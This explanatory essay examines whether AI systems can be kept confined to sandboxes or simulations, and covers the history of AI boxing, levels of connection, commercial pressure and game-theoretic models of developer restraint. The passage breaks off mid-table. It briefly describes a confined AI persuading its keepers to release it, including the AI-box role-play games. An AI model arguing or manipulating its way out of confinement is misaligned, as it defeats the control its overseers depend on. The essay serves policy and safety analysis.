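# Can AI Systems Be Kept in Simulated Environments? Enforcement Under Commercial and National Competition

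## What confining AI to simulation means, and where the idea comes from

AI confinement, also called AI boxing or AI containment, is the practice of keeping an AI system in an environment from which it cannot act on the outside world. The environment is normally a sandbox, a sealed or simulated computing environment where people can watch the system run. The opposite is connection, which means giving the system a channel to the outside, such as internet access, an email account, software tools or the controls of a machine.

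Programmers routinely confine ordinary software. A broader proposal is that developers should build and run advanced AI only in sandboxes, with no power to act on the outside world, until somebody has shown it to be safe. This rule would have to bind companies that earn money by connecting AI to the world and governments that gain power from doing so. It could fail because the sandbox doesn't contain the AI, or because the people in charge open the sandbox or never use one. Most of the early writing is about the first problem, though the writers repeatedly had to consider the second.

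The word "sandbox" also has a legal meaning, which causes confusion. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets companies try out a new product under supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. The product may serve real customers over the open internet. A company could truthfully tell a parliament that its AI is "in a sandbox" even if the system's network access is unrestricted.

### From computer security to AI

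The technical problem is older than the worry about intelligent machines. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to run a program so that it could pass information only to its caller, the person or program that started it. In his 2022 essay *The AI containment problem*, Roman Yampolskiy traces AI confinement to this question and reviews Lampson's four rules. A confined program may not call other programs. If it does call an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. The caller must be able to determine what goes into every channel to the outside, including channels not designed to carry information. Finally, a supervisor, in practice part of the operating system, must check that the traffic matches what the caller specified. Lampson called this last rule "enforcement". Software can enforce it on a single computer, but enforcing a rule across an industry would require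 an institution.

The idea of confining programs that leak information was later extended to dangerous AI. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) credits this step to Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, who suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could study their outputs and use them safely.

### Chalmers's "leakproof singularity"

The best-known version of the idea comes from David Chalmers, a philosopher who works mainly on consciousness. He presented it in a talk in 2009 and published it in 2010. He used "singularity" to mean a rapid rise in machine intelligence, in which each generation of systems designs a smarter one.

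A blogger's account of the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), shows why simulation attracted Chalmers. He considered four ways of getting to greater intelligence. Direct programming was "really hard", brain emulation would be difficult to extend, and learning was "still hard". He favored simulated evolution inside an accelerated virtual world, which he thought was both the most plausible route and the safest. Confinement would then be a fairly small burden on developers, because the intelligence would emerge in a simulated world anyway. The AI systems on sale in 2026 were instead built through machine learning, largely from text that people had written.

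In the published version Chalmers wrote "AI" for a system of human level, "AI+" for one above that level, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. His proposal runs roughly like this:

1. Build the system in a virtual world. A system with a body in our own environment might compete with people for space and energy, and could hurt them physically.
2. Let nothing out. The designers set the laws of the simulated world so that no action inside it has effects outside. Chalmers's shorthand was "no red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that lets people leave a simulation.
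3. Let as little in as possible. Nobody talks to the system or gives it human texts, and the designers leave few signs that its world has a designer at all. A system that understood human psychology could work out what would persuade its keepers to open the door.
4. Observe. Researchers study the system's behaviour and its internal processing in many different environments, perhaps over several generations of systems.
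5. Connect by stages. If the system looks benign and useful, its keepers first allow limited communication. Later they link it to machines in our world and give it access to its own code.

If the system looks bad, it stays in the simulation. Chalmers thought that switching the simulation off might be unacceptable, since destroying conscious systems would be a form of genocide, but the people running it could slow the simulation down and work on something else.

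He then conceded that a truly leakproof singularity is impossible, "or at least pointless", because an AI system is useful only if it affects people somehow. At a minimum, people have to observe it, and observing it lets some information out. Its creators can also choose to release it. They will presumably keep some means of giving it internet access or a body, and many of the benefits depend on that access. A system that can talk to them could argue for its release by describing the diseases it would cure, or the people who would otherwise die in the coming days. He thought that confining an AI++ was almost certainly hopeless.

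Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, had already tested the human part of this in role-play. He played the confined AI, another person played the gatekeeper, and they communicated only by text chat. Yampolskiy reports that Yudkowsky secured his release in three of five games. Five games are weak evidence, and the persuader was an ordinary human, but in each of those three games a person abandoned a rule they had resolved to keep.

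Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems. An AI or an AI+ would be much less able to find a way out than an AI++, so he expected that people could, at least at first, observe such systems without giving them any control. He thought even an imperfect simulation was safer than starting with robots. The drawbacks he listed were mostly about computing. A simulated system is limited by the hardware it runs on, and simulating anything like a whole physical world takes enormous processing power. These limits did not trouble him much, because a slower system gives its observers more time.

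The third step has fared worst since. A language model is trained on huge quantities of human text, so developers let the information in before there is any system to confine. They can still control only the system's outputs and connections.

Chalmers wrote only briefly about whether developers would accept such limits. He noted that some constraints could slow the work or reduce its results, and that developers may tend to ignore them where financial, intellectual or military competition drives the work. He said the practical issues deserved attention but largely set them aside. In a footnote, he described discussing the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. The consensus there was that the American government would not try to prevent AI of this kind, because prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power got it first. One conversation at a military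 academy is weak evidence of what governments will do. The discussion was about an outright halt, but the same reasoning applies to confinement wherever it slows a country down.

### Should anyone ever open the sandbox?

Yampolskiy, who works at the University of Louisville, treated the proposal as an engineering task. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined the confinement problem for AI and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. The protocol grades communication with the system from none to unrestricted, and it favours "safe questions", which a human could in principle answer without the system. For example, a researcher with two possible cures for cancer might ask which one to pursue first. The answer would save time, but the researcher could have found the better cure alone. Yampolskiy hoped only that this approach might delay the harm while people drew some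 benefit.

He was stricter than Chalmers about releasing the system. According to Chalmers, he thought nobody should ever do so, even with reason to believe the system was benign. In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers wrote that he was not sure he agreed, because somebody will probably produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and it is presumably better if the first one is benign.

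This dispute depends on whether confinement can be enforced. If a rule of permanent confinement bound everyone, Chalmers's reply would lose its force, because there would be no careless rival to get ahead of. If compliance is voluntary, the careful developer keeps a benign system confined while someone else connects a worse one. Chalmers called the unconfined system "probably inevitable", but his only argument was the progress of technology. Even if someone eventually connects a system, that could take a long time, and Yampolskiy wanted delay. Chalmers's reply also assumes that observers can tell a benign system from one that merely behaves well under observation. If they can't, releasing their candidate first gains nothing.

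Chalmers had a similar worry about another proposal in the same exchange. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted to build an "AI Nanny", a system that would watch for attempts to build more advanced AI and prevent them until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same ability, so by the time it is ready, a more capable ordinary system will probably exist already. Enormous coordination might prevent this, but he doubted it was feasible, and a single breakaway project could undo it.

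It is doubtful that technical measures can keep very capable systems confined. In 2012, Yampolskiy described a general consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain such confinement, and the containment failures of 2026 have added to the doubt.

### The simbox

Jacob Cannell revived the idea in 2022 for systems built with deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. His essay, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, proposes using "simboxes", or simulation sandboxes, to test AI agents for altruism. Small societies of agents grow up in a simulated world, where they learn, cooperate and compete without ever finding out that it is simulated. Human judges watch from outside and score how far each agent serves the interests of the others. Information generally flows only outward. The agents do not know they are being judged and never receive the scores, so they cannot learn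 to perform for the judges.

In the final test, one agent wins decisive power over its world. It must then either bring all the others back to life and empower them at the cost of its own life, or keep permanent power at their expense. Cannell argues that since nobody needs to explode nuclear weapons to test them any more, and car makers run their designs in simulation, it would be reckless to test AI, which is probably more dangerous, in the only world there is.

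Chalmers feared that competition would lead developers to set constraints aside. Cannell instead expects market incentives to guide the work, much as competition on shared benchmarks has guided AI research so far, provided testing stays cheap. He describes the core challenge as exploring designs efficiently without an excessive "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe.

A car maker simulates the model it means to sell, but a simbox agent could not be sold as it is. It has to be ignorant of our world, so it could not answer a customer's email. The simbox therefore tests a design, which the developer would have to train again on human knowledge before selling it. It is an open question whether the altruism would survive that second training, and this uncertainty would give a developer in a hurry a fair excuse for not waiting for the simbox results.

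### Five levels of connection

Few real systems are fully sealed or fully free, and a five-level scale describes most of the cases in between. The scale refers to agents, which in the commercial sense are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and to embodied AI, which senses and acts through a physical machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone.

| Level of connection | What crosses the boundary | Everyday example |
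|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed simulation | Nothing except what researchers see when they watch | A program that learns a racing game on an offline computer |
| 2. Humans read outputs | Answers go to a person, who decides what to do with them | A chatbot without web access that redrafts a letter |
| 3. Live data comes in | The system also receives current information | An assistant that reads today's train times and suggests a departure |
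| 4. The system acts online | The system sends messages, spends money or changes files | An agent that buys the train ticket |
| 5. The system controls machines | The system moves physical things | A driverless taxi |

Chalmers's leakproof world and Cannell's simbox are at level 1. Level 2 corresponds to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions.

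Most commercial AI in late 2026 runs well above that. The leading products are at level 4. They are agents that write and run code, handle correspondence and operate other software, and they are sold by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Many simpler chat products stop at level 3. Driverless taxis and warehouse robots, a smaller part of the industry, are at level 5. Hardly anyone sells a system at level 1, because customers pay for work done in the real world.

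The levels overlap. A web search brings in live data but also sends out a query, so level 3 already includes a little of level 4. A bigger problem for any rule is that the level depends on how a model is installed, not on the model itself. A hospital can run a model offline to summarise notes while a shop lets the same model issue refunds, and modest programming can turn one arrangement into the other. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the developer may never learn which arrangement a user has chosen.

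### Three rules that people confuse

A call to "keep AI in the box" can mean quite different things. Yampolskiy sorted proposals of this family into restricted deployment, where the system exists under limits, and prevention of development, where it does not exist at all. Restricted deployment needs dividing again, according to whether the limits ever end. That gives three rules:

- Test in a sandbox before release. The developer confines the system, studies it, and connects it once it passes. This is Chalmers's rule, and Cannell's.
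- Stay in the sandbox permanently. People may use what the system produces, but nobody ever connects it. This is the rule that Chalmers attributes to Yampolskiy.
- Do not build the system at all.

A company that tests a model in a sandbox for six weeks and then gives it web access has followed the rule requiring sandbox testing but broken the rule requiring permanent confinement, even if it was completely open about what it did.

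Each rule also raises a different enforcement problem. Testing before release delays the developer, and the likely dispute is over who decides that the testing is finished. Permanent confinement rules out most of the system's uses, and the temptation to break it grows as the system improves, because a more capable system is more useful once connected. A ban on building would be enforced at an earlier stage, by inspectors who would look for chips and training runs and would not need to know what any finished system is connected to.

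Proposals of this last kind are as old as the others. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw the production of more powerful processors, but later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, urged researchers to give up some lines of work altogether. He thought enforcement would require verification, meaning checks that other parties are keeping their commitments, like that for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale. Yampolskiy has moved in this direction since his confinement protocol. In *Don't Build Gods*, an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, he calls controllable superintelligence a misguided goal.

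## What companies give up by keeping AI confined

The more a company loses by confining its AI, the harder a confinement rule is to enforce. In a 2010 online discussion of Chalmers's paper, one reader objected that people want machine intelligence to help them reach their own goals, and that a machine confined to a virtual world can't help. The reader expected developers to use test environments, but not to keep systems in them permanently.

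In a similar discussion, somebody suggested putting the problem inside the simulation, where the AI would solve it and people outside would read off the answer. Another reader replied that designing a simulated world rich enough to contain our problems would take more intelligence than the AI had. This is too strong as a general claim, since engineers can simulate the airflow over a wing without simulating a whole world. It is more convincing for the work that most companies want done, such as settling insurance claims, which come from real customers and cannot be settled in a simulation.

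### Tools and agents

A company might try to keep most of the value by selling answers and leaving the actions to people. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a "tool" and used Google Maps as his example. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

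The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose the competition with agent AIs. Agents get more done, and in Gwern's view the ability to act also makes them more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole task by at most a factor of 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so a faster AI can at most double the firm's trading speed while the overseer remains.

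Companies also give up more speed by keeping a human overseer as their AI improves. Suppose an AI system takes nine minutes to prepare a refund and a clerk takes one minute to approve it. Removing the clerk saves a tenth of the time, which may not be worth the risk. If the next model prepares the refund in nine seconds, the clerk takes up 60 of the 69 seconds, and removing the clerk makes each refund more than seven times faster.

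This reasoning holds only where the human check is the slow part. A drug trial can take years, so a chemist who spends a week reading an AI system's suggestions adds almost nothing to the total time. A company can also hire more clerks to handle more refunds, though each customer waits as long as before and the company pays more wages.

Gwern also argues that human checkers eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess players find out within hours whether a decision was right, but a hospital might not learn for years whether its doctors improved on an AI system's advice. It would therefore have much weaker evidence for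 dropping the doctors' check.

A less familiar argument is that making choices can make a system more intelligent. Such a system can pick the examples that will teach it most, spend more computation on hard questions, search for a better design for itself, or run an experiment to get data that nobody has. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

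AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is one of Gwern's examples. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, and it became superhuman only by playing against itself. It was an agent, but it needed no power over anything outside the game, so this training could have taken place at level 1, in a sealed simulation. Most of the choices on Gwern's list are similar. A system can select its own training examples or test new designs in an offline data centre, and it needs an outside connection mainly to get fresh data from the web, experiments or customers. The intelligence argument is therefore much weaker against confining systems than against limiting them to prediction.

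Some critics of Gwern go further and argue that even agents get most of their intelligence from prediction on fixed data, with the ability to act added on top. But they do not claim that a company limited to tools would earn as much as one selling agents. Gwern's economic argument is stronger than the one about intelligence, and the 2026 sales figures give some idea of how much more agents can earn.

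### What customers pay for

Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. About 80% of that came from charges based on how much work the models did. More than 1,900 customers had each paid at least $1 million over twelve months. Growth slowed in the summer, but Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts third-quarter revenue alone at almost $17 billion.

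Not all usage-based revenue comes from agents, because a customer can also pay by volume for text that a person reads. The investment site inter.capital reports that annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the company's total had already passed $9 billion a year in January. Claude Code therefore brought in at most about 28% of revenue at that point. This share understates the role of agents, since many customers build their own on Anthropic's models.

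Companies still spend little on AI for work outside software. Employers on Anthropic's business plan pay an average of under $75 a month for each office worker who does not write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic is trying to increase that spending. In September 2026 it began merging its chat product with Cowork, an agent that opens files and operates other programs, so that users can move from a simple question to a multi-step task in one conversation. A regulator who wanted to allow the questions but forbid the tasks would have to split a single product.

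A June 2026 study by OpenAI and three universities measured use, not money, by counting the output tokens (small pieces of text that a model produces) from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's agent. Codex produced 63.3% of the tokens at outside organisations, 16.5% among individual users, and 99.8% among OpenAI's own staff, according to Virtualization Review (2026).

The last number probably reflects how people use agents when agents are free and everyone around them knows how to use one. The researchers called OpenAI an unusually favourable setting. Counting tokens also overstates the importance of agents, because they produce a lot of text as they work. Only about 17% of active users at outside organisations used Codex, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), though that was up from close to zero in August 2025. Companies clearly want agents, but how much they gain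 from them is less clear because, as The Next Web points out, the study has no data on whether agents improved the work or finished it sooner.

Some of this revenue would survive confinement. A coding agent can work on a copy of a company's software in an offline sandbox, run its tests and hand the finished changes to a programmer, who reads and installs them. This is level 2, where humans read the outputs. The agent could no longer look up current documentation, install new components or repair a live service, but the company would still get much of what it pays for, as long as somebody has time to read the changes.

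That condition may fail. Franzen reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. Anthropic also plans for agents that work for weeks at a time, with millions of copies running at once. If a programmer approves a thousand changes a day without reading them, the agent is nominally at level 2 but in practice acts at level 4 with a short delay.

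A strict rule would also apply to developers' internal use of AI. Their researchers use agents to write code and run experiments on the company's own computers, which brings in no direct revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build the next AI. A developer that believes this would see confinement as a threat to its future models as well as its current sales.

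### Machines and the reality gap

At level 5, where AI controls machines, confinement removes the whole product, because a customer who orders a taxi gets nothing from a system that only recommends a route.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is the largest example with public figures. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half of the miles its cars drove had no passenger on board, so high ridership does not necessarily mean high profit. The service is still expanding quickly. It was operating commercially in 13 metropolitan areas at the start of September (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), and in late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly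 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Humanoid robots are a much smaller business, and investors are paying mostly for what they expect it to become. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. In September of that year, investors valued one American maker, Figure, at $39 billion. Several governments also subsidise robots as part of their industrial policy.

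Developers of embodied AI have a second reason to want connection, because systems trained in simulation perform worse in the physical world, a problem called the reality gap. A simulator only approximates friction, the give of a rubber fingertip or the delay in a motor, and a system in training learns to rely on the simulator's errors. Simulated pedestrians are also more predictable than real ones.

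In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI's robotics researchers measured the gap between simulated and real-world performance. They trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to one requested position after another, and counted how many turns it managed in a row, up to a limit of 50. The median was 50 in simulation and 13 on the physical hand. Even that result depended on domain randomisation, which varies the simulated friction, weights and colours so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. Without it, the median on the physical hand was zero.

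In a newer approach, engineers build the simulator by training a neural network on video and sensor recordings, rather than by writing down the laws of motion. The network learns to predict what a robot's sensors would detect after a given action. The robot can then practise in the simulator, which costs less than practising in the real world and breaks nothing.

How much physical data this saves depends on the task. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues had a four-legged robot learn in this way from its own experience. It learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour of real time, with no engineered simulator. The chip maker NVIDIA reported in 2025 that it had generated 780,000 artificial robot movements in eleven hours by combining an ordinary simulator with a learned one. Adding them to real recordings improved its humanoid model's performance by 40% over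 real recordings alone. But walking on a laboratory floor is much simpler than driving in a city, and a company's report on its own product is weaker evidence than an independent test. Both projects still needed recordings from the physical world.

Those recordings don't have to come from a connected AI system, however. People can drive the cars and operate the robot arms by remote control while the sensors record, and the AI can train on the recordings in a sandbox. Companies can therefore still train embodied AI under confinement, although this is slower and more expensive than letting thousands of driverless taxis collect data while they earn fares. They can't sell services such as driverless taxi rides while the AI is confined.

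### Where reading the answer is enough

Some of the most impressive AI work of 2026 needed very little connection to the outside world. In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, verified it, and human experts then worked through it.

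Proving theorems suits level 2 almost perfectly. The question and the answer are both text, and Lean can check the proof on an offline computer. Mathematicians don't have to trust the system that found the proof, but they must confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they meant to prove. A sealed system would presumably lose some time if it couldn't look up recent papers, but its operators could load a library of them into the sandbox beforehand. The drawback is that few customers pay for theorems.

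Work in biology pays better and needs more contact with the world. OpenAI reported in November that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, 2026). Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five target molecules. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets (UA.News, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026).

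A design of this kind is a string of letters, which a confined system can output for a person to use as easily as a connected one can. But nearly nine in ten of these designs failed, and nobody could have known for certain which ones without making the proteins, so the value came from the model and the laboratory together. As long as people run the laboratory, confinement adds little delay, because making and testing a protein takes much longer than reading a list of candidates.

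Companies would give up more by confining AI if laboratories could run themselves. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA describes an AI system that proposes a hypothesis, designs the experiment, has automated equipment carry it out, studies the results and starts again. ARIA sees potential for a "massive acceleration" of discovery, but writes that only early signs of it are visible. If that acceleration happens, a person who carries results between the sandbox and the equipment would become the slowest step, as in Gwern's trading firm.

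*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, offers the most developed plan for getting scientific value from AI without building an agent. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have two parts. One would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. A chemist could ask how likely a compound is to damage the liver, then ask for the reasons behind the estimate. The system would have no goal that it could advance by choosing one answer over another.

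Bengio and colleagues think a Scientist AI could help human researchers, check the actions that other AI systems propose and block the dangerous ones, and help people build more capable AI safely. They also argue that its probabilities are enough to work out which experiment would be most informative. If they are right, Gwern's claim that a system must be an agent to choose good experiments is too strong.

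LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, set out a formal safety case for an AI predictor in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. Separate code that people can inspect handles any searches or other tools. The argument rests on stated assumptions and covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, unintentional mistakes or larger agents that somebody might build on the predictor.

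LawZero is researching such agents itself, and its plan to use the predictor as a guard assumes that other companies will keep connecting their agents to the outside world. Scientist AI is a good answer to the fear that confinement would mean giving up AI-assisted science, but it would not drive taxis or process refunds, and it would not replace the revenue from systems that do.

AI designs that earn more revenue also attract more funding. LawZero has raised a little over $35 million in total. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in 2026, roughly 1,900 times as much. This gives Anthropic's design far more money to grow, but the ratio exaggerates the difference in funders' confidence in the two designs, because a research nonprofit needs far less money than a company that has to rent data centres for millions of users.

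### Benefits kept and lost at each level

The table assumes a rule that stops a company at the level shown. Each level keeps the benefits of the levels above it in the table.

| Highest level allowed | Benefit kept | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed simulation | Safety research; practice in games and simulators | Nearly all sales |
| 2. Humans read outputs | Proofs, protein designs, drafts, and code that a person installs | Current information; any work too fast or too plentiful for people to check |
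| 3. Live data comes in | Up-to-date research, advice and forecasts | Finished tasks, such as a refund paid or a live service repaired |
| 4. The system acts online | Software and office agents, the fastest-growing part of the business | Driverless rides, robot labour, self-running laboratories |
| 5. The system controls machines | Everything | Nothing |

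## When one competitor's restraint holds and when it fails

How much a company loses by confining its AI depends partly on its rivals. A company that sells only systems whose answers a person reads will lose customers who want an agent if a rival sells one, but not if every developer accepts the same limit. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when restraint holds under this pressure.

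### Two developers and one choice

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to confine their AI or connect it. The numbers stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit, and higher is better.

| | B confines | B connects |
|---|---|---|
| A confines | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A connects | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B confines, A gets 3 by confining and 4 by connecting. If B connects, A gets 1 by confining and 2 by connecting. A gets one point more by connecting in both cases, so A connects. B is in the same position, so both connect and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had confined. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because even a developer that fully believed its rival's promise to confine would do better by connecting.

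If the value of mutual confinement rises from 3 to 5 and the other numbers stay the same, A does best to confine when B confines, since 5 beats 4. A still does best to connect when B connects. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma, and it has two stable outcomes: both confine or both connect. Both developers prefer mutual confinement, and trust is enough for them to reach it. If A puts the chance that B will confine at p, confining is worth 5p + (1 − p) to A and connecting is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), so A does better to confine whenever p is above one half.

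Mutual confinement could be worth that much if connection is dangerous. Suppose the original payoffs apply, but once either developer connects, both face a possible disaster with an expected loss of 2 points each. A lone connector now gets 2, its rival gets −1, and two connectors get 0 each, while mutual confinement still pays 3. These are the assurance game's payoffs with 2 subtracted from each, and the choice is the same because it depends only on the differences between payoffs. A still has no reason to confine alone, because once B has connected, A faces the disaster either way and gets one more point by connecting too.

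Some executives talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. But saying so at a conference commits them to nothing, and a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say it, because it would gain if the others paused.

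Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a petition acknowledging that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. That would be true in both games, so the petition doesn't show which one the companies are playing.

### Repeated rounds and slow detection

Real developers choose every month whether to keep their AI systems in simulation, so they can avoid the outcome of a one-time prisoner's dilemma, in which both connect their systems to the real world. Each can keep its systems confined as long as the other does, and connect them permanently once it catches the other connecting.

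Whether this threat works depends on patience and on the speed of detection. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of one point in the next round, so that a patient developer has a d close to 1. Let k be the number of rounds for which a cheat can connect before its rival notices and responds. A developer that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round. A cheat gets 4 for k rounds and 2 in every round after that. Summing the discounted payoffs and cancelling a common factor leaves 3 on one side and 4 − 2d^k on the other. Confinement is therefore stable if

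d^k ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 0.5.

d must be at least 0.5 if the rival notices after one round, about 0.84 if it takes four rounds, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve. An agreement that impatient developers would keep if detection were quick therefore fails when detection is slow.

The value of d depends on both how much a company discounts the future and how likely it thinks a next round is. A company that discounts the future at an ordinary rate of 10% a year, and is sure the contest will continue, would keep the agreement even if a breach could stay hidden for seven years. If it also sees an even chance each year that the contest will end, perhaps because somebody has built an unbeatable lead, the longest tolerable delay in detection falls to about ten months. Developers who expect the race to end soon therefore need much faster detection than those who expect to compete for decades.

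In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) treats detection as a matter of chance. With the payoffs used here, his condition requires d to be at least 1/(1 + q), where q is the probability of noticing a breach in any one round. That means d must be at least 0.8 if q is 25%, and about 0.91 if q is 10%. He assumes there are no false alarms, though in practice they could end an agreement that both sides had kept. He also proves that if this threat fails to sustain permanent cooperation, no other response to the same alarms would succeed, provided a cheat can always secure what it would get if everyone cheated. With these payoffs, a developer that connects always gets at least 2, so a stronger punishment has to come from outside.

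In the simple game, a firm that cheats loses its advantage as soon as its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which a firm that secretly speeds up keeps a lead even after its rival finds out. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low relative to the profits from racing, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, no matter how quickly they detect cheating. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain it only if they detect cheating within a certain time. When the danger is high enough, they can sustain it however long detection takes, although racing also remains stable if each firm expects the other to race.

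The model covers how fast developers build AI systems, not whether they connect them to the outside world. The lasting lead it describes also applies to connection, because a developer that secretly connected its system would keep the customers and data it had gained.

Detecting a rival's actions faster can sometimes make restraint harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop. When detection is fast, a firm loses little by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and then stopping too. If both firms do this, neither stops. In one numerical example, each firm believes there is about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. As detection speeds up, it reaches a point where the firms can no longer stop together. Detection must become about four times faster than that before a firm is willing to stop first.

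### What a penalty has to cost

A legal penalty can work in a single round, without patience or trust. In the prisoner's dilemma above, connecting gains a developer 1 point whatever its rival does. A penalty deters if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from connecting.

The penalty has to exceed 2 points if the authorities catch half of all breaches, and 10 points if they catch one in ten.

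A developer pays a fine only if somebody notices the connection, proves it, and collects the money after the appeals. If each step succeeds half the time, the overall probability is 12.5%, and the fine must be more than eight times the gain to deter a breach. A developer that expects to earn an extra $2 billion by connecting would have to face a fine of over $16 billion. A start-up could not pay that, and raising a fine beyond what a company owns does little more to deter it. In such cases, better detection is a stronger deterrent than a larger fine, and so is a non-financial penalty, such as closing the service or prosecuting executives.

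The formula also leaves out where the rival is. Suppose a country's law deters A while B, in another country, is free to connect. A obeys and gets 1, and B gets 4. The penalty has worked, but A now has a strong reason to lobby against the law or move abroad, and A's government may also worry about B's lead.

### Racing to the precipice

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer either confines its system or connects it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats caution as a matter of degree and allows any number of competitors. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.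 The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Applied to confinement, *s* could represent how thoroughly a developer tests its system in a sandbox before connecting it.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the team values that at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

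Each team cuts its precautions until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra risk. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and the teams take complete precautions if μ/(*en*) is 1 or more.

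The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as the difference between minimum and maximum precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
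| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
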